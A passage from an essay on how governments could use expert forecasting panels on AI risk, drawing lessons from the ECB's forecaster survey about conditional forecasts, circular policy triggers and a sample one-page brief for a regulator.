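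An AI risk panel's summary should give each number together with the event it refers to and the report's main qualification. The disputed paragraph could have read: "The median superforecaster expects an AI system to beat superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench by 2028, but many respondents think the test favours AI." Someone who didn't write the summary should check every sentence, including the headings, against the full report before release. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for LEAP's ninth wave gave a "roughly 5x increase" in the probability of an AI catastrophe if progress is rapid instead of slow. That is right for the 2050 median, which rises from 1% to 5%, and the 2100 median, which rises from 2% to 10%, but the 2030 median rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%.

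## Using the panel in decisions about AI

Even with an accurate summary of a panel's forecasts, officials still have to decide what to do about them. The ECB has been doing this for more than 25 years. Its Governing Council sees its panel's forecasts before the public does and considers them alongside other evidence, without using a formula to set interest rates from them.

### What the ECB does with its panel

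The Council receives the results before the public does, and ECB staff use them to check their last projections and to start the next ones. If the panel's inflation forecast moves away from the staff's, somebody has to find out why. Members can help by explaining in writing their forecasts, the risks they see and any changes since the previous round.

The staff also ask one-off questions, 68 of them by early 2024. In April 2020, before official statistics showed the effects of the pandemic, they asked members how it would affect the economy. According to Allayioti and colleagues, most members expected severe restrictions to last until the end of that month and output to stay below its previous level until at least 2022. They also thought weak demand would lower inflation more than supply problems would raise it.

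Two other special questions informed the ECB's 2021 strategy review. In 2019 and 2020, when the bank was aiming for inflation "below, but close to, 2%", the staff asked members which rates they considered consistent with that aim. The median respondent gave a range of 1.7% to 2.0%. Everyone who answered accepted 1.8% and 1.9%, and more than three-quarters also accepted 1.7% and 2.0%. In the review, the ECB made its target symmetric, so that inflation below 2% is as undesirable as inflation above it.

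An AI regulator could test a vague rule in the same way before enforcing it. If half of a panel thought "adequate safeguards" required outside testing and half didn't, the regulator would know the phrase needed a clearer definition.

### How governments have used AI surveys

There is much less public evidence that governments use AI surveys. Karger and colleagues presented their survey on AI and the US economy at a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for Congress, and they thank the audience for its feedback. That is a reasonable start, but far less than a quarterly cross-check. The median respondent in each of their groups expected annual growth of 2.5%, while government agencies and private forecasters typically expected 2.0% over the medium run, a gap that ECB staff would investigate.

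The AI Impacts surveys have reached policymakers through reports such as one by Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, which addresses several of its recommendations mainly to the US government. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as a strong signal, because prediction markets and models based on computing power moved the same way. They give little weight to any particular year and recommend preparing for a range of futures. This is sensible because the survey's dates depend so much on its wording.

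Canada's government has also used expert judgement in a scenario exercise. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a one-day exercise that CIGI held with the Privy Council Office in spring 2025. People from government, universities and business worked through possible futures. Such an exercise can expose gaps in a country's plans, but it can't show whether experts have become more worried since the last one unless the organisers also record the experts' probability estimates.

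US intelligence agencies paid for large forecasting tournaments, which showed that groups of forecasters could be accurate and that basic training improved their judgement. But attempts to bring probabilities and forecasting training into intelligence analysis "have fallen flat due in large part to internal politics", according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo *Collaborative Intelligence*. The tournaments' organisers had also favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over those that mattered most for policy. The memo recommends that officials help write the questions, and that agencies present the forecasts as a complement to their analysts' work, not a replacement.

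Some advice to governments is confidential, so surveys may have had more influence than the public record suggests. Still, the founders of a new panel shouldn't assume that officials will use good forecasts. Before the first wave, the founders should find at least one ministry that can name a decision the answers will inform.

### The record behind the advice

Officials also need to know how wrong a respected panel can be. The table shows the ECB panel's average errors in forecasting inflation, in percentage points. A positive figure means inflation was higher than the panel expected.

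| Period | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 2009–2019 | −0.16 | −0.35 |
| 2020–2023 | 3.04 | 5.19 |

Over the first two decades, the errors nearly cancelled out, although the one-year forecasts missed by an average of about 0.7 points in either direction. In the last period, the two-year forecasts were all too low, averaging 1.45% while inflation averaged 6.65%.

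The ECB's own projections did about as badly. In early 2021 the two sets of forecasts were close partly because both groups of forecasters had missed the same things, so an official who compared them might have been wrongly reassured. A cross-check is most useful when the two sets of forecasts rely on different evidence.

Much of the panel's error came from its assumptions. ECB staff ask members what they expect for oil prices, the exchange rate, the ECB's interest rate and labour costs. Using surveys from April 2010 onwards, Allayioti and colleagues found that errors in these assumptions accounted for around 80% of the variation in errors in one-year inflation forecasts. Oil prices mattered most and labour costs not at all. Most members take their oil price assumptions from the futures market, so they tend to make similar errors at the same time.

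The 80% figure needs some care because a wrong interest rate assumption could be a result of a wrong inflation forecast as well as a cause of it. Interest rate assumptions explained little before 2022, when inflation was already surging, and the ECB then raised rates because inflation was high. But the figure for the central banks' own projections is similar, at about three-quarters, with energy prices again the main cause.

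Panelists should therefore state their main assumptions as numbers. Suppose Paula forecasts that AI dosing software will cause 40 serious errors in 2030, assuming that 1,000 hospitals will use it. If 3,000 hospitals are using it by 2029, the regulator can triple her forecast to 120 without waiting for patients to be harmed. If 120 errors then occur, her original forecast will look bad on its own, but the stated assumption will show that she was right about the number of errors per hospital and wrong only about how quickly hospitals would adopt the software.

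For a panel on AI risk, the most useful assumptions are probably those about how fast AI progresses, how widely people use it, and what governments do. LEAP's panelists have already underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts from November and December 2025 of the best score on a hard programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

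The advance was less dramatic than this makes it look. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and the leading models before it had solved three between them. But a regulator who had used the median forecast to schedule rules for such systems would have planned for 2030 and needed the rules about five years earlier.

### When a forecast includes the regulator's own decision

Government action is the hardest assumption to handle, because the government is also the reader. Suppose AI systems are starting to control power grids, and a regulator is considering a rule that would require human operators as a backup. Panelists put the chance of a major AI-caused blackout by the end of 2032 at 30% without the rule and 5% with it. They think there is an 80% chance that the regulator will adopt the rule. Asked simply how likely the blackout is, they answer:

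0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

Suppose panelists put a risk at 10% because they expect the regulator to act. If the regulator reads 10% as safe and does nothing, the risk becomes 30%, even though no panelist made a mistake.

The same misreading can distort a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose the blackout would cost $40 billion and the rule costs $6 billion. A regulator who takes 10% as the risk without the rule thinks the rule can save at most 10% of $40 billion, or $4 billion, and rejects it. In fact, the rule lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, which saves an expected $10 billion.

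Central bankers know a version of this problem. In the 1990s, economists discussed whether a central bank could base its policy on private inflation forecasts, tightening when they rose above its target and loosening when they fell below it. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) showed that a strict version of this policy typically has no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which forecasters take into account everything they know, including how the bank will respond, and make no systematic errors.

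If the policy worked perfectly, forecasters would expect inflation to be on target whatever was happening to the economy. Their forecasts would never move, so the bank would learn nothing from them about the shocks it had to offset.

In the blackout example, suppose the panelists know that the regulator has promised to adopt the backup rule if their forecast is above 15% and to do nothing otherwise.

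| What panelists expect | Their forecast | What the regulator does | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 5% | Nothing | 30% |
| No rule | 30% | Adopts the rule | 5% |

The regulator's response makes any forecast the panelists give wrong, because a forecast above 15% leads to a risk of 5%, and a forecast of 15% or lower leads to a risk of 30%.

Bernanke and Woodford also found that broader policies based on forecasts are especially prone to indeterminacy, where more than one set of expectations is consistent with the policy. Suppose a minister will fund a new AI inspectorate only if the panel gives it at least a 50% chance of operating by 2030. If panelists expect the minister to fund it, they say 90% and the minister funds it, but if they expect a refusal, they say 10% and the minister refuses. Both forecasts would be reasonable, but the minister couldn't use either to judge whether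 the inspectorate is a good idea.

They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of how the economy works. Several central banks now guide policy with forecasts they make themselves. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand base their projections on how they intend to set interest rates. Because the assumption about policy is part of the bank's own plan, the bank doesn't have to guess what outsiders believe about its intentions.

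An AI regulator needs engineers who can explain how a backup rule would prevent blackouts. A panel can challenge their estimates or supply some of the inputs, but it can't replace the engineers.

### Asking what each choice would lead to

The panel's staff can avoid much of the confusion by asking for the parts of the forecast separately. If the chance of the rule is 80%, an overall forecast of 10% could come from any of these beliefs:

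| Risk with the rule | Risk without it | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 0% | 50% | 10% |

The rule is useless in the top row and prevents every blackout in the bottom row. Sarma and colleagues think officials make so little use of forecasts partly because officials who hear that an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether they could change that chance.

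Publishing only the conditional forecasts would be a mistake, though. Faust and Leeper argue in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* that readers find it very difficult to work out what a central bank expects from forecasts that depend on an assumed interest rate. They recommend that banks first publish the interest rate they expect, then their overall forecasts for goals such as inflation, and conditional forecasts last. In the grid example, a hospital can't decide how much to spend on generators from the 5% and 30% alone. It also needs to know that the rule is 80% likely, or that the overall risk is 10%.

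A panel could follow such answers for decades. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, takes the US SPF as a model for tracking beliefs about these risks and about which policies might work. In Karger's survey of the US economy, for example, respondents predicted how each of six policies would change economic growth and the share of people in the labour force, both overall and if AI progress is rapid.

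The experts also said whether they supported each policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. A person can believe that a policy would work and still oppose it because it costs too much or restricts people's freedom. The staff should report these answers separately from the forecasts, so that a minister doesn't mistake the experts' politics for their predictions.

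Policy questions also have to be specific. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years fell from 18 under business as usual to 5 with "pragmatic mitigations". The experts evidently thought safeguards would help, but a government can't tell from this which safeguard to pay for. The count also depends on the threshold chosen, since a risk that drops from 11% to 9% counts as much as one that drops from 30% to 9%. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% level as a reference point, not an objective threshold.

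### What LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios can show

In LEAP's wave on catastrophic risk, the Forecasting Research Institute used a different kind of condition, asking for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The median expert's answers included these:

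| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The scenarios are useful for planning. Reported cybercrime losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so a police force should expect them to more than double even if AI progress is slow. As 2030 approaches, officials can also see which scenario the world is closer to and give more weight to its forecasts.

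It is tempting to go further and conclude that slowing AI down would cut the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points. That doesn't follow, because a world with rapid progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways too. In an invented example, the great powers are equally likely to race each other or to cooperate:

| | Race | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI progress is rapid | 90% | 10% |
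| Chance of catastrophe, at any speed | 11% | 1% |

If progress turns out to be rapid, there is a 90% chance that the powers are racing. If it is slow, there is a 90% chance that they are cooperating. An expert who believed all this would therefore answer:

if progress is rapid: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

if progress is slow: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These are exactly LEAP's medians, yet speed has no effect on the risk. A government that slowed AI progress without ending the race would still face an 11% chance of catastrophe.

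Real experts do seem to think that speed itself adds risk. Optimists and pessimists in LEAP agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The true effect is therefore probably above zero, but it could be smaller or larger than eight points. It would be larger if, for instance, progress tended to be rapid in worlds where researchers had found good ways to make AI safe. When the Institute introduces the wave, it says only that the scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

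Staff can get closer to estimating a causal effect by asking panelists about a particular action. But panelists who imagine that parliament has passed a strict AI law may also imagine the disaster that prompted it, which would affect their answers. To limit this, the staff could ask them to suppose first that a bill passes by one vote, and then that it fails by one vote. The two worlds would be nearly identical on the day of the vote, so most of the difference between the answers should reflect the law.

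However, nobody can score both answers. If the bill passes, there will be no outcome to check against the forecast of what would happen if it failed. The closest test would be a comparison with a neighbouring country that rejected a similar law, but that comparison would be rough.

### Automatic triggers or advice

Some governments may want to go further and write the panel into law. A statute could, for example, require developers of powerful AI systems to have a licence as soon as the panel's median forecast of a major accident within ten years exceeds 20%. Companies would know the rule in advance, and a minister under pressure from them couldn't keep delaying the requirement.

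The circularity problem is one reason to avoid such a statute, since panelists who expected licensing to work would lower their forecasts and so prevent licensing. Members would also be tempted to answer strategically. If 140 members of a 300-person panel put the chance above 20% and 160 put it below, 11 of the 160 could bring in licensing for a whole industry by raising their answers from 19% to 21%. Members who worked for AI companies would have a motive to lower theirs.

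Chance alone would also set off the trigger sooner or later. Suppose the experts' real opinion stays just below the threshold for ten years, but each quarterly wave has an independent 5% chance of producing a median above it. The probability of at least one false alarm in 40 waves is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires", even those based on AI capabilities rather than opinion. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to choose a threshold in advance, they argue about its significance once AI has crossed it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. RAND's researchers would instead use such events as a signal to reassess plans, such as when an AI system completes software projects lasting several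 weeks on its own.

If the panel's results are purely advisory, on the other hand, officials can ignore them, as the experience of the US intelligence agencies shows. A reasonable compromise is to require the regulator to respond to certain results. If the median among matched panelists stayed above 20% for two waves in a row, the regulator would have 60 days to publish what it intended to do and why. Requiring two waves would cut the chance of a false alarm over ten years from 87% to about 9%. A false alarm would create some paperwork for the regulator, and panelists would have less to gain from exaggerating because their answers alone couldn't bring in licensing.

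Binding emergency measures should depend on evidence that panelists can't change by changing their answers, such as safety tests and accident reports. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before release, while help for workers can respond to actual changes in jobs and wages. But testing laboratories and retraining programmes take time to set up, so a government has to start work on them before it needs them.

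A panel can probably help most with these slow decisions. Deciding whether to train 200 inspectors over the next five years requires a forecast, because the decision has to be made before there is any direct evidence of what will happen, and an error of a year or two in that forecast wouldn't ruin the plan.

### A one-page report for a regulator

*Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a competition run by the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, in which entrants turned forecasts about AI into advice for officials. The organiser pictured an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, and gave entrants a four-page template. A panel that reports every quarter needs only one page, as long as readers can also see the full results. The one-page brief below uses the blackout example, and all of its figures are invented.

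| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to require human backup operators wherever AI controls a power grid. The regulator decides by March 31, 2028. |
| Event | An AI failure cuts off power to at least 1 million people for 24 hours before the end of 2032. |
| Risk if you adopt the rule | Median 5%; middle half of members, 2% to 9% |
| Risk if you don't | Median 30%; middle half of members, 12% to 45% |
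| Chance that you adopt it | Median 80% |
| Overall forecast | Median 10%. This assumes that you will probably adopt the rule. Do not read it as the risk of doing nothing. |
| Change since the last wave | Risk without the rule: up from 26% to 30% among 212 matched members, and from 25% to 30% among all members |
| Main disagreement | A fifth of members put the risk without the rule below 5%, because they expect grid companies to keep backup operators anyway. |
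| Main assumption | AI will control 40% of grid capacity by 2030, compared with 10% now. |
| Track record | Of 12 earlier forecasts about power grids, four outcomes fell within the middle half of the panel's range. About six should have, so the ranges may be too narrow. |
| Other evidence | The regulator's engineers estimate a 20% risk without the rule and 4% with it. They assume that AI will control 25% of capacity. |
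| Reasons to look again early | AI controls more than 25% of capacity before 2029, or operators fail a drill in taking back control. |
| Regulator's reply | Decision, reasons, date, and when to review the result |

The panel's staff fill in every row except the engineers' estimate and the reply, which come from the regulator. They should put the two conditional risks above the overall forecast, because a hurried reader is likely to remember the first number on the page.

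In this example, the panel and the engineers disagree about the risk without the rule, but they also make different assumptions about how much of the grid AI will control. Before arguing about whose judgement is better, the regulator should ask each side to repeat its estimate using the other's assumption. If the engineers' figure rises to 30% when they assume 40% of capacity, the two sides disagree only about how quickly the grid companies will adopt AI, which the regulator can check with those companies.

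The regulator's reply should be public and stay attached to the report. The Federation of American Scientists recommends regular reviews of how forecasts influenced decisions and how those decisions turned out, which nobody can do years later if officials never wrote down their reasons. If the regulator still hasn't replied when the next wave comes out, the panel's staff should publish the page with the reply left blank.
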